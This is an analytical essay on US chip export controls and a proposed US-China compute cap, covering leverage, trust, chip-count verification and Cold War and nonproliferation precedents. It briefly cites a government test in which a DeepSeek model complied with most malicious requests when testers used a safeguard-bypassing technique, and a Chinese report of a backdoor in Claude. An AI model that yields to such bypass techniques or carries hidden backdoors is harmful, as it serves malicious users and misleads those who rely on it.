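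American politicians have not treated the present lead as room to slow down either. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the importance of staying ahead (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). If an eight-month lead is not enough, Anthropic needs some reason to think that an 18-month lead would be. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that nobody has given up much of it to be more cautious.

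Since then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has followed his September call for a slowdown with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards them. A lead would be more useful for safety if the companies that held it followed his advice to be more cautious.

But Amodei coupled the September appeal with a demand for pressure on China, asking Washington to sell it neither powerful AI chips nor chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Chinese experts quoted by Qi went further and said that Americans who wanted a slowdown and Americans who opposed one shared the aim of containing China. Part of this is propaganda,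 but the call for tighter controls would have made it harder for anyone in Beijing who wanted a mutual slowdown to take up the idea.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in what it recommends, because it competes with Chinese AI companies. Its proposals would restrict those companies' chip supply, cut off their access to American models and promote American AI abroad. In its favourable scenario, Chinese companies compete only in a small group of autocracies. Anthropic would benefit from this even if the longer lead never produced an agreement on safety. Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to explain by self-interest, since a slowdown would restrain Anthropic too.

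The company's best evidence concerns the dangers of Chinese models. It cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. It also says that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. These figures are a reason to want careless developers to stay behind, but they are not evidence that Beijing would be more willing to sign a cap if those developers did.

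Anthropic claims that a commanding lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, but none of its recommendations offers China anything in return for cooperating. Bessent made a similar but simpler claim during the Beijing summit. According to Domino Theory, he told CNBC that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were "this far ahead of us". He may be right about discussions, but China gives up very little by talking and would have to give up much more to accept a cap.

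### Trading relief for a pact

Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In an interview with The Wire China, reported by Domino Theory, he called the export controls "an act of aggression" and said they had not prevented China from creating powerful AI. He therefore thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for an AI safety pact.

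China has built powerful AI despite the controls, but they may still have delayed it. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". Mallaby's premise also undermines the trade he wants. A concession works best when it is worth more to the country receiving it than to the country making it. If the controls barely hold China back, Washington would give up little by lifting them, but Beijing would have little reason to offer anything in return.

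Washington has already made one large concession on chips by deciding to license the H200, but Beijing largely turned it down. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) criticised the decision at the time because the United States got little in return.

Washington did not publicly ask for any limit on AI in return for the chips, so this was not a fair test of Mallaby's idea. It still suggests that finished chips alone may be a weak inducement. Beijing would probably concede more for the machines and memory, but those would also do the most to shorten China's breakout time.

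McGuire objects that loosening the controls would require Washington to let China catch up and then hope for the best. That is a good objection to granting relief first and getting Chinese promises later. But Mallaby proposes an exchange, and Washington could withhold relief until China had carried out part of its side of the deal.

Some people would loosen the controls without asking for a pact. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to increasingly capable Chinese chips. The article also argues that the controls seem to have limited effect, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have built highly capable models despite them, and the Chinese company Zhipu has built one with Huawei chips that costs much less than comparable American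 models.

The argument depends on superintelligence being some way off. People who want a compute cap mostly fear that superintelligence is close, so they cannot easily use this argument. If they are wrong about the timing, both the controls and the cap are less necessary.

Mallaby's bargain is impossible if Washington will never lift any of the controls. The US would then have to offer China something else, such as a stricter limit on American AI than it would otherwise accept.

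### Threatening to restrict more

After DeepSeek released its r1 model in January 2025, Goldstein and Salib argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the rational American response was international collaboration rather than a race. By October 2026, they had concluded that the United States must also be prepared to threaten "throttling", which their subtitle ties to trade, to obtain a mutual deal. They believe China will reject any deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

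McGuire expects China to sign when it is far behind, while Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse terms that would keep it behind. Both could be right, because China might want American restraint more as the gap grew and still reject a deal that made the gap permanent. But Washington would then have to offer terms that let China eventually catch up, and McGuire wants pressure partly so that Washington can avoid offering them.

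There is some support for the premise that China would refuse a cap that kept it permanently in second place. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. But China might accept staying second for some years under a cap that allowed it to narrow the gap.

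A threat differs from McGuire's steady pressure because China can avoid the threatened restrictions by signing the cap. Washington could therefore threaten new restrictions while refusing ever to lift the old ones, as long as it still had something left to restrict.

Washington still has some restrictions it could threaten to impose. The November rule lets Chinese companies keep renting capacity in data centres inside the United States, as Stan reported in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026), and Washington could end that access. It could also withdraw the H200 licences, or restrict the servicing of chipmaking machines that Chinese factories already own. McGuire would close all the loopholes at once, which would remove most of what Washington could threaten. The November rule had a similar drawback, because Washington restricted rentals abroad without publicly offering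 to hold back if China agreed to limits on AI. It could now use those restrictions as leverage only by offering to relax them.

China also has to believe that Washington would carry out the threat, and it has reason to doubt this. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Beijing's controls on rare earths "spooked" the Trump administration into a technology détente. Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, under which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions while China keeps supplying critical minerals.

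Beijing can make such threats with little effort. It had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November, so it could restore the ban by letting the suspension lapse. A threat to restrict trade could easily lead to a contest over which economy could stand the losses longer, and both governments could forget the cap.

Washington's decision to tighten the rules days before the Shenzhen summit is evidence on the other side. It risked retaliation, and the summit still went ahead. Chinese officials now have some reason to think that Washington will act, but less reason to think that it would hold back if China did what it asked. If they expect new restrictions anyway, they gain nothing by signing a cap. Washington would therefore have to pair the threat with a believable promise to stop adding restrictions while China kept to the cap.

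Some opponents of tighter controls, including Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, want to keep China dependent on American compute. Rhodium Group describes this as a bet that dependence will give Washington strategic leverage. A country that relies on American technology has more to lose if Washington withdraws it. Beijing seems to have understood this, which is probably one reason it turned down the H200.

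Selling chips also gives Washington poor leverage. It can stop the next shipment, but China keeps the chips it has already bought and could use them in a breakout. Renting out compute in American data centres would give Washington better leverage, because the cloud companies could cut off access and leave China with no extra chips. If Chinese companies came to rely on that compute, Washington could threaten to withdraw it, so Beijing would probably try to limit how much they rented.

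### Keeping the controls out of the talks

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander oppose using the controls as leverage in the AI talks. In their Brookings article, they recommend a modest exchange of technical best practices, without negotiations. The two governments would discuss shared risks such as cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, but not export controls, open-source policy or Chinese access to American models. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy writes that the dialogue could begin with information about risks and ways of reducing them, with no expectation of an agreement at this stage.

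Thorbecke also wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, arguing that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". She would count the talks as a success if each side learned enough about the other's fears, and what it was doing about them, to stop suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration.

Keeping chip controls separate from the talks has worked for small steps. Chinese complaints about chips took up part of the Geneva talks in 2024, but in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel without settling anything about chips. McGuire would also keep the controls off the agenda, but he would tighten them during the talks. Chinese officials would then face growing restrictions that they could not discuss there, and they would have little reason to regard the controls and the talks as separate.

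Exchanging information is a limited way to reach a compute cap because it doesn't oblige anyone to stop a training run. But it could change what the two governments want. If it convinced both that nobody could control a more powerful system, Washington would need much less leverage over China.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* proposed a slightly more ambitious version, in which the two sides would explore slowing frontier development at the September dialogue, define urgent safety concerns and share research. The official results that month included nothing on a slowdown.

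If Washington never intends to lift the controls, discussing them separately from the cap at least lets it avoid hinting at relief it will not give. But the two subjects would be hard to keep apart once officials began to discuss numbers. A Chinese delegation could hardly agree on how many chips each country may own or use without raising the American rules that affect how many China can get.

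## What the controls do to trust and to verification

A limit on chips would work only if each government could believe the other's count, and critics of the export controls say the controls have destroyed the trust this requires. "Trust" here can mean Beijing's beliefs about American aims, each side's confidence that the other is complying, or officials' willingness to talk at all. A government can distrust its rival's motives and still accept a count that its own inspectors have checked.

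### What Beijing believes about American aims

The controls give Beijing fairly clear evidence of what Washington wants. In September 2022, three weeks before the first rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Chinese officials who conclude that Washington wants to hold China back are mostly right, so explaining the controls better is unlikely to change their minds.

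There is little direct evidence of what China's leaders believe. An essay on the website China-US Focus says China widely sees the American-led framework for AI as an exclusive system of rules and alliances. Thorbecke, in a column reposted by the Jewish World Review, thinks the hard part is persuading Chinese officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back. She thinks they already take the risks seriously. The research group Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

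Chips are only one cause of the suspicion. Xiao also mentions American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, and Treasury Secretary Bessent's talk of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. On the Chinese side, a national database of software vulnerabilities reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Lifting the chip controls would not resolve these disputes.

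If the US agreed to a cap, Beijing would learn something about American aims, because a government that wanted only dominance would be unlikely to accept a limit that removed most of its lead. Beijing would learn much less from a loose cap with the controls still in place, since a government seeking dominance might sign that too.

### Confidence that the other side is complying

Confidence in compliance depends mostly on what inspectors can see. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls can concentrate AI compute in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that must take part in monitoring. That advantage lasts only while the chips stay where the sellers think they are.

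China can count American chips more easily than the United States can count Chinese ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The largest owners are American. Beijing would therefore worry mainly about what American chips were computing, while Washington would also worry about how many chips China had.

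### Willingness to talk

American and Chinese officials have kept talking while the controls were in force, but their AI dialogue now takes place within trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced the September round. That ministry also protests against American chip rules, so a dispute over chips could delay AI talks more easily than if a technical agency ran them.

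Scientists are more likely than officials to stay away from US–China meetings, because a government can send an official, but a scientist who fears losing a visa can decline the invitation. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they need places, perhaps in other countries, where taking part won't bring political trouble or make later travel harder. Xiao does not blame the chip controls in particular. The lack of contact matters for a cap because the two governments would need such scientists to design the inspections.

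Each side can also learn from these meetings how seriously the other takes the risks. Sheehan (2026) explains in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that American officials can't simply believe their Chinese counterparts when they say they test for some danger, but can often tell from conversation whether they have thought hard about it. Sheehan calls trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary" at this point. He doubts that binding, enforceable agreements are possible now, and wants the United States to walk away if China is interested only in trading safety measures for chips.

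### Triolo's argument

Anthropic argues that a larger American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, objects in a post quoted by Domino Theory that Anthropic never explains how deeper safety talks would survive the diplomatic effects of "sharper competitive denial". He expects technical dialogue to become harder if Americans publicly describe Chinese progress as the product of illicit copying, loopholes and authoritarian ambition.

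Triolo objects both to the denial of technology to China and to the way Americans talk about it. The administration would lose almost nothing by changing its own language, though it could not make Congress or Anthropic change theirs. It would lose much more if it stopped denying China the technology.

A defender of the controls could reply that they had already damaged trust in 2022. If Beijing made up its mind about American aims then, another rule would change little, and easing the old ones would not restore its earlier view. The H200 case supports the point about easing, since Washington relaxed its rules on the chip in January 2026 and got no visible goodwill in return. But the offer came with a revenue share and compulsory testing in the United States, so it is weak evidence of what a simpler concession might achieve.

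The rule of 16 November is a better test of whether new restrictions still do harm. It threatened offshore rentals that Chinese firms were already using legally (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The timing was also provocative, because Bessent had been promoting the AI dialogue only days earlier (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

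The presidents still met. On 19 November, three days after a new American restriction, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi publicly called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

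This is good evidence that the leaders can keep talking despite a new restriction, but weaker evidence against Triolo, who was writing about technical dialogue. There appears to be no public account of whether the exchange due in November took place. The presidents also had other reasons to meet. Ng reports that Trump raised farm exports, Iran's nuclear programme and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

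The Commerce Ministry's protest, reported by Global Times, also suggests that China still had some trust in Washington to lose. The ministry was partly complaining about whether Washington keeps to its understandings, and those at issue are much more recent than 2022. A cap would depend more on American reliability than on whether China thinks well of American motives. The reply is therefore half right, since easing the controls might gain Washington little trust, but tightening them can still reduce that trust. This conclusion rests on less than three weeks of evidence, and China may yet retaliate.

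### Wagman's pact without trust

Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would instead design a safety pact on the assumption that Washington and Beijing will never trust each other. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research or an unusual jump in chip use, and on which kinds of development must slow or stop when those signs appear. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each government finds it rational to comply.

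That answers much of the worry about motives, since Beijing could sign such a pact while believing that Washington wanted to hold it back. The pact would still need officials willing to admit inspectors and experts willing to work out what to inspect. Wagman also thinks it more realistic to agree on when to slow down than to negotiate a permanent limit, so a fixed compute cap goes further than the agreement she defends. Her proposal also needs reliable chip counts, because nobody can recognise an unusual jump in chip use without knowing roughly how many chips there were before.

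### Why an honest declaration would be a confession

Verification would start with the baseline declaration. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors visit the declared data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

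The controls make it awkward for China to list its chips honestly. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers have brought between about 200,000 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents into China. By listing them, Beijing would admit that Chinese companies had evaded American law on a large scale. American rules also forbid people to use or service goods they know were exported illegally, so the owners remain exposed to American penalties for as long as they run the chips.

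Declaring even Chinese-made chips could incriminate the companies that use them. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach the controls, and many of those chips probably contain dies that TSMC supplied in violation of the controls. A complete declaration could thus give American prosecutors evidence against many of China's leading AI companies.

Inspectors would want serial numbers to compare with Nvidia's records and see which chips were missing. But a serial number also leads back to the first buyer, and from there to the smugglers. Chinese companies would have reason to protect their suppliers, particularly if they expected the cap to fail and wanted to buy from them again.

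If China left some of the smuggled chips off the list, Washington would struggle to prove it. A declaration of 200,000 smuggled chips would be within the estimated range, so it might be accurate, but it might also omit another 1.1 million. If China could run the undeclared chips together, they would complete 10^27 FLOP in about 25 days.

An amnesty could make it less risky to declare smuggled chips. The United States would promise not to prosecute or blacklist the owners of any chips declared by a certain date. Tax authorities have made similar offers to people with hidden foreign accounts, reducing penalties for those who come forward and keeping severe ones for those who don't. After the deadline, an undeclared chip would be a violation of the cap, and China could no longer explain it away as an old customs offence.

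The amnesty would have to cover only chips that reached China before some earlier date, preferably before anyone knew an amnesty was coming. Otherwise smugglers would hurry to bring in more. The negotiators would also have to decide whether to protect the middlemen. Protecting them would require Washington to drop cases against people who had knowingly broken its laws, but Chinese owners might withhold the serial numbers if the middlemen were not protected.

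Many in Congress would probably see an amnesty as a reward for smuggling, since China would keep hundreds of thousands of chips that the controls should have kept out. Washington could demand that China surrender them instead, but then every owner would have a reason to hide them.

Inspectors working alone could not count on finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous systems need less compute. Satellites can usually spot a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

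Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of ten megawatts rests on a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size in satellite images and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the program was not looking for disguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that a cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents could stay secret if its owner tried to hide it. A cluster of 100,000 would complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

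### Chips from a separate supply chain

New chips are easiest to track when a few well-known companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms in South Korea and the United States make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The United States can therefore learn a lot about the supply of Nvidia chips without asking China.

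Outsiders know less about chips that Chinese companies make for Chinese customers than about chips China imports legally. The ranges in ChinaTalk's estimate are a rough guide to the difference. The top of the range is 1.4 times the bottom for legal imports, twice the bottom for Chinese-made chips, three times for chips rented abroad, and seven times for smuggled chips. The controls have pushed Chinese companies away from legal imports, which outsiders can count most accurately, and towards the other three sources.

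A Chinese supply chain would be partly visible, because chip factories are large and rare. Koopmanschap and Barten think no country could currently build a secret factory capable of making frontier AI chips. If Beijing let inspectors into the factories, they could count new chips as they were made. They would have to count finished chips rather than processor dies, since a shortage of memory can leave many dies unused.

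Inspectors would find it hard to count the chips that China had made before they arrived. They could check China's declaration of its Nvidia chips against an American company's sales records, but for Huawei chips the sales records would also be Chinese. If China later expelled the inspectors, Washington would lose its best information about new Chinese chip production when it needed that information most.

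The controls cause only part of this, because Beijing wants its own chip industry anyway. The equipment controls may even help inspectors by limiting how many factories in China can make advanced chips.

### Location checks and the H20 dispute

Chips could also report where they are, which would spare inspectors some visits. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, servers in known places send messages to a chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else. The method could reveal only a general location, and inspectors would not need to enter the building. It could help Washington catch smugglers and help both governments verify a cap.

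Beijing has already treated such checks as a threat. On 31 July 2025, just over two weeks after Nvidia announced it would resume selling the H20 in China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

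Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. This made China's suspicion that the H20 contained a backdoor look less far-fetched, though it did not show that the chip had one.

The inquiry also suited Beijing's policy of favouring domestic chips, so it is hard to say how much of the alarm was sincere. Sincere or not, Beijing could make the same accusation against any location check that Washington imposed on its own.

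China might object less if the checks applied equally to chips in both countries, engineers from both sides could examine the design, and neither government could secretly alter it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a second processor beside each existing chip could do the reporting. Most of the technical methods they discuss would take years to develop, while physical inspections could start immediately. China would find inspectors intrusive too, but it could at least watch what they did.

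### A longer breakout time that is harder to estimate

The controls lengthen China's breakout time but make it harder for Washington to know how long it is. The table below uses the low and high ends of ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China. It compares the present stock with what the stock would be if Nvidia openly added three million H200s, each counted as one H100-equivalent. The times are for an open breakout without preparation.

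| | Chips in China, H100-equivalents | Time to complete 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Present stock | 1.15–3.0 million | 96–252 days |
| With three million H200s added | 4.15–6.0 million | 48–70 days |

With the extra chips, Washington could estimate how long a breakout would take to within about three weeks. Without them, its shortest and longest estimates are five months apart, although the true uncertainty is probably smaller because all three sources of chips are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. But a cautious American government would plan for the shortest time, which is 96 days with the present stock and 48 with the extra chips. In an open breakout, the delay is therefore worth more to Washington than the better estimate.

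The balance is different in a secret breakout, where only undeclared chips matter. Three million H200s sold openly and kept under inspection would add nothing to that hidden stock, whereas the controls give smugglers a reason to keep adding to it. Legal sales would not remove the chips already hidden, and a government planning to cheat would want unrecorded chips whatever it could buy openly. But ordinary companies would have less reason to smuggle, so fewer unrecorded chips would be available to that government.

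Uncertainty about the count could also make the cap harder to negotiate. American officials would probably assume a figure near the top of the range and ask for more inspections or a lower ceiling to be safe. If the true figure were near the bottom, Beijing would face demands based on chips it did not have, and it could not easily prove that they did not exist.

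## Earlier arms agreements signed while trade restrictions stayed or were lifted

Governments have limited missiles, nuclear technology and chemical weapons while some of them restricted exports to others. They have also lifted restrictions to get a deal, and they once persuaded a naval power to accept a smaller fleet than its rivals. Nobody has negotiated a compute cap under export controls, and the restricted countries all differed from China in important ways, but these agreements still give some idea of what a restricted country will sign.

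### The Western embargo and the missile agreements

From January 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated an embargo on the communist countries through an informal body in Paris, the Coordinating Committee (CoCom). The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) describes CoCom's three lists, which covered weapons, nuclear materials, and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. By the 1970s, the Soviet Union and China faced the same controls.

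The embargo was in force when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Moscow in May 1972, and the agreements did not change it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors, later 100, and the Interim Agreement barred both from building new silos for intercontinental missiles.

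Moscow wanted freer trade, but it does not appear to have made ending CoCom a condition for limiting missiles. In October 1970 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told Nixon that trade between the two countries was "almost a vacuum", and Nixon replied that it would grow if political relations improved, as Yungblyud and Ilyin recount in *Debate Around U.S. Foreign Trade Legislation as an Element of Détente* (2023).

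The balance of weapons seems to have mattered more to the Soviet government. Washington proposed the talks in December 1966, but Moscow avoided a clear answer until May 1968, when it could expect to match the American arsenal in numbers, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. A weaker embargo can hardly explain the change, because CoCom's list only shrank from 161 items in 1965 to 156 in 1969.

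The embargo loosened in practice as the arms talks advanced. The list had shrunk only to 149 items by 1976, but the value of sales CoCom approved as exceptions rose from $19 million in 1969 to $124 million in 1972 and $214 million in 1977. In 1977 its members rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31.

Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that the administration had used trade concessions "as a political instrument", withholding them when Moscow misbehaved and granting them when it cooperated. After a breakthrough in the arms talks in May 1971, Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador that Nixon had approved a delayed sale of equipment for making vehicles and a licence for $200 million of metalworking machines.

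Some of the concessions had obvious military value. GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a study by Congress's auditors, found that in 1972 officials licensed machinery for making precision ball bearings four months after unanimously recommending refusal, although they knew the machinery would probably ease shortages in the Soviet armed forces. In March 1972, two months before the Moscow summit, Nixon dropped American objections to allied sales of chipmaking technology to Poland, the first export of that technology to the Soviet bloc.

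CoCom's rules stayed in place, but the Soviet Union got a growing number of exceptions and could expect more if relations went well. This weakens CoCom as an example of unchanged controls.

The Soviet Union also built its own missiles, so the embargo could make them less accurate or more expensive but could not leave Moscow short of the weapons that SALT limited. China, by contrast, is short of the chips that a compute cap would limit.

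The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* points out that Cold War controls were also easier to enforce because the two blocs traded little with each other, partly by Soviet and Chinese choice. Even then, the Soviet Union found substitutes. In 1962, the United States tried to stop its allies from selling large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the attempt delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipemaking.

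CoCom did not end the missile agreements. Brezhnev and President Carter signed SALT II, the successor to the Interim Agreement, in June 1979. Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments pledged to keep to its terms, according to a State Department history reposted by Time.Graphics (2018). The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, eight years after CoCom disbanded.

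The trade concessions did not last as long. In 1978 American officials licensed a company to give the Soviet Union its technology for coating engine parts. They suspended and then revoked the licences in 1980, based on essentially the same information they had used to approve them. By then the company had handed over all the technical data.

### The trade agreement that Moscow refused

The Soviet Union did abandon a trade agreement over American restrictions. In that agreement, signed in October 1972, the two governments promised each other the tariff treatment they gave their most favoured trading partners. The United States could not grant this treatment until Congress changed the law. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik then proposed an amendment denying it to communist countries that restricted emigration. They mainly wanted to make Moscow let Soviet Jews leave.

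Moscow made some concessions on emigration, and Kissinger spent nearly two years bargaining with both sides. But in October 1974 Gromyko wrote to him that the Soviet government had given no assurances about it and expected Washington to lift its trade restrictions unconditionally, as JTA reported in *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*. Congress passed the amendment in December and also capped official American credits for trade with the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years.

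Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, complained to Kissinger on 18 December that $75 million a year was "next to nothing" for two such large countries, according to his own record, *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1974). He also protested that Moscow would be worse off than in 1972, when it could borrow without special conditions, and that Congress was interfering in Soviet internal affairs. In January 1975 the Soviet government told Washington that it would not trade on this basis.

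Arms talks continued anyway. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed on the outline of a new missile treaty. In their statement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), they scheduled negotiations in Geneva for January 1975. On 15 January, the day after Washington announced the Soviet decision on trade, Dobrynin hosted Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller for lunch. Dobrynin's record of the meeting (1975) mentions a recent message in which Brezhnev urged both sides not to lose heart over trade and to seek progress on everything else. Kissinger told Dobrynin that a strategic arms agreement would be the main result of Brezhnev's next visit.

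Dobrynin was writing for his superiors and had reason to portray the relationship as calm, but the CIA's *Soviet Union Eastern Europe* (1975) supports his account. It reported the next day that East European governments, following Moscow's lead, were blaming Washington for the failure of the trade agreement while describing détente as continuing.

Yungblyud and Ilyin think the amendment seriously damaged political relations and helped leave détente without the economic foundation it needed to survive the early 1980s. They may be right, although US–Soviet trade still roughly doubled, from $1.19 billion in 1973 to $2.3 billion in 1976. SALT II took more than four years to finish, but disagreements over Angola and new weapons also delayed it.

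Moscow turned down trade on terms it found humiliating, but still kept arms control separate from trade. It could do so because a missile treaty served its interests whether or not it got cheap credit. Beijing may have turned down the H200 partly because it, too, found the terms humiliating.

### Nuclear exports and the right to nuclear energy

Nuclear export controls are a closer match for the chip controls because they cover the same technology that a treaty limits. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, recognises five countries as nuclear powers. All its other members give up nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination".

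The treaty also contains its own export control, which every signatory accepted. Under Article III.2, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), members may not supply nuclear material, or equipment designed for making it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can check the material.

Exporting countries later went further by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. According to the group's own account (2026), they did so after a nuclear explosion, which was India's 1974 test. The group now has 48 member governments, and its export control lists also cover ordinary industrial goods that could help a weapons programme. The suppliers wrote these rules without the agreement of the countries that buy from them.

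Many of the buyers have complained ever since. In *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019), the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT called on every party to the treaty to respect Article IV fully. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that developing countries see the controls as infringing their rights under Article IV. Some suppliers have also resisted. South Africa was the main objector when other suppliers wanted to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries that accepted more intrusive inspections.

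Both the treaty and the group have survived these objections. Governments extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Most of its members had joined before the suppliers organised, so their staying shows only that they tolerated the later controls. But South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, which had each run an ambitious nuclear programme of their own, joined the treaty in the 1990s, well over a decade after the group formed.

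The bargain suits most of these countries. They can buy reactors and fuel as long as inspectors have access, and few of them want to enrich uranium themselves. They also benefit when their neighbours give up nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil, for example, cared a good deal about each other's programmes.

China's leaders want a leading AI industry, whereas most NPT members can do without a nuclear arsenal. Nuclear suppliers will also usually sell a reactor to a country that accepts inspections, but the United States currently withholds its best chips from China even if the buyer would accept them. A rule that released chips to inspected sites would resemble Article III.2 much more than the current controls do.

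### Chemical exports under a total ban

In 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through legal trade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet: The Australia Group* (2023). The next year 15 countries began to coordinate their controls on such chemicals in what became the Australia Group.

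Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. According to the Australia Group's summary, it bans everyone from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Members of the group were already restricting their supply of chemicals when countries outside it had to decide whether to accept the ban. The convention is therefore a better test than the NPT of whether a restricted country will sign.

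China, India, Iran and others objected to the Australia Group's export controls. They could point to Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids members to keep restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention and hold back peaceful trade in chemicals. Critics ask why a country that has given up chemical weapons and admits inspectors should still need a special licence. The group's members answer that their controls help enforce the ban and so don't conflict with it.

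In August 1992, as negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention were ending, Australia told the other delegations that the Australia Group would review its export controls, aiming to remove them for countries that fully complied with the convention. Most critics of the controls signed the convention, and the controls are still in place more than three decades later. The Australia Group (2026) reported that its 42 countries and the European Union met in Paris in June and reaffirmed their commitment to the group's work.

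China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 but has never joined the Australia Group. It widened its list of controlled chemicals in 1998 to show that it took the problem seriously, according to a study for the UK's Foreign and Commonwealth Office. It has also kept up its objections. A second SIPRI paper (2025) identifies three General Assembly resolutions that China proposed on the peaceful uses of technology, in which developing countries renewed their criticism of all the export control groups. India, by contrast, joined the Australia Group in 2018.

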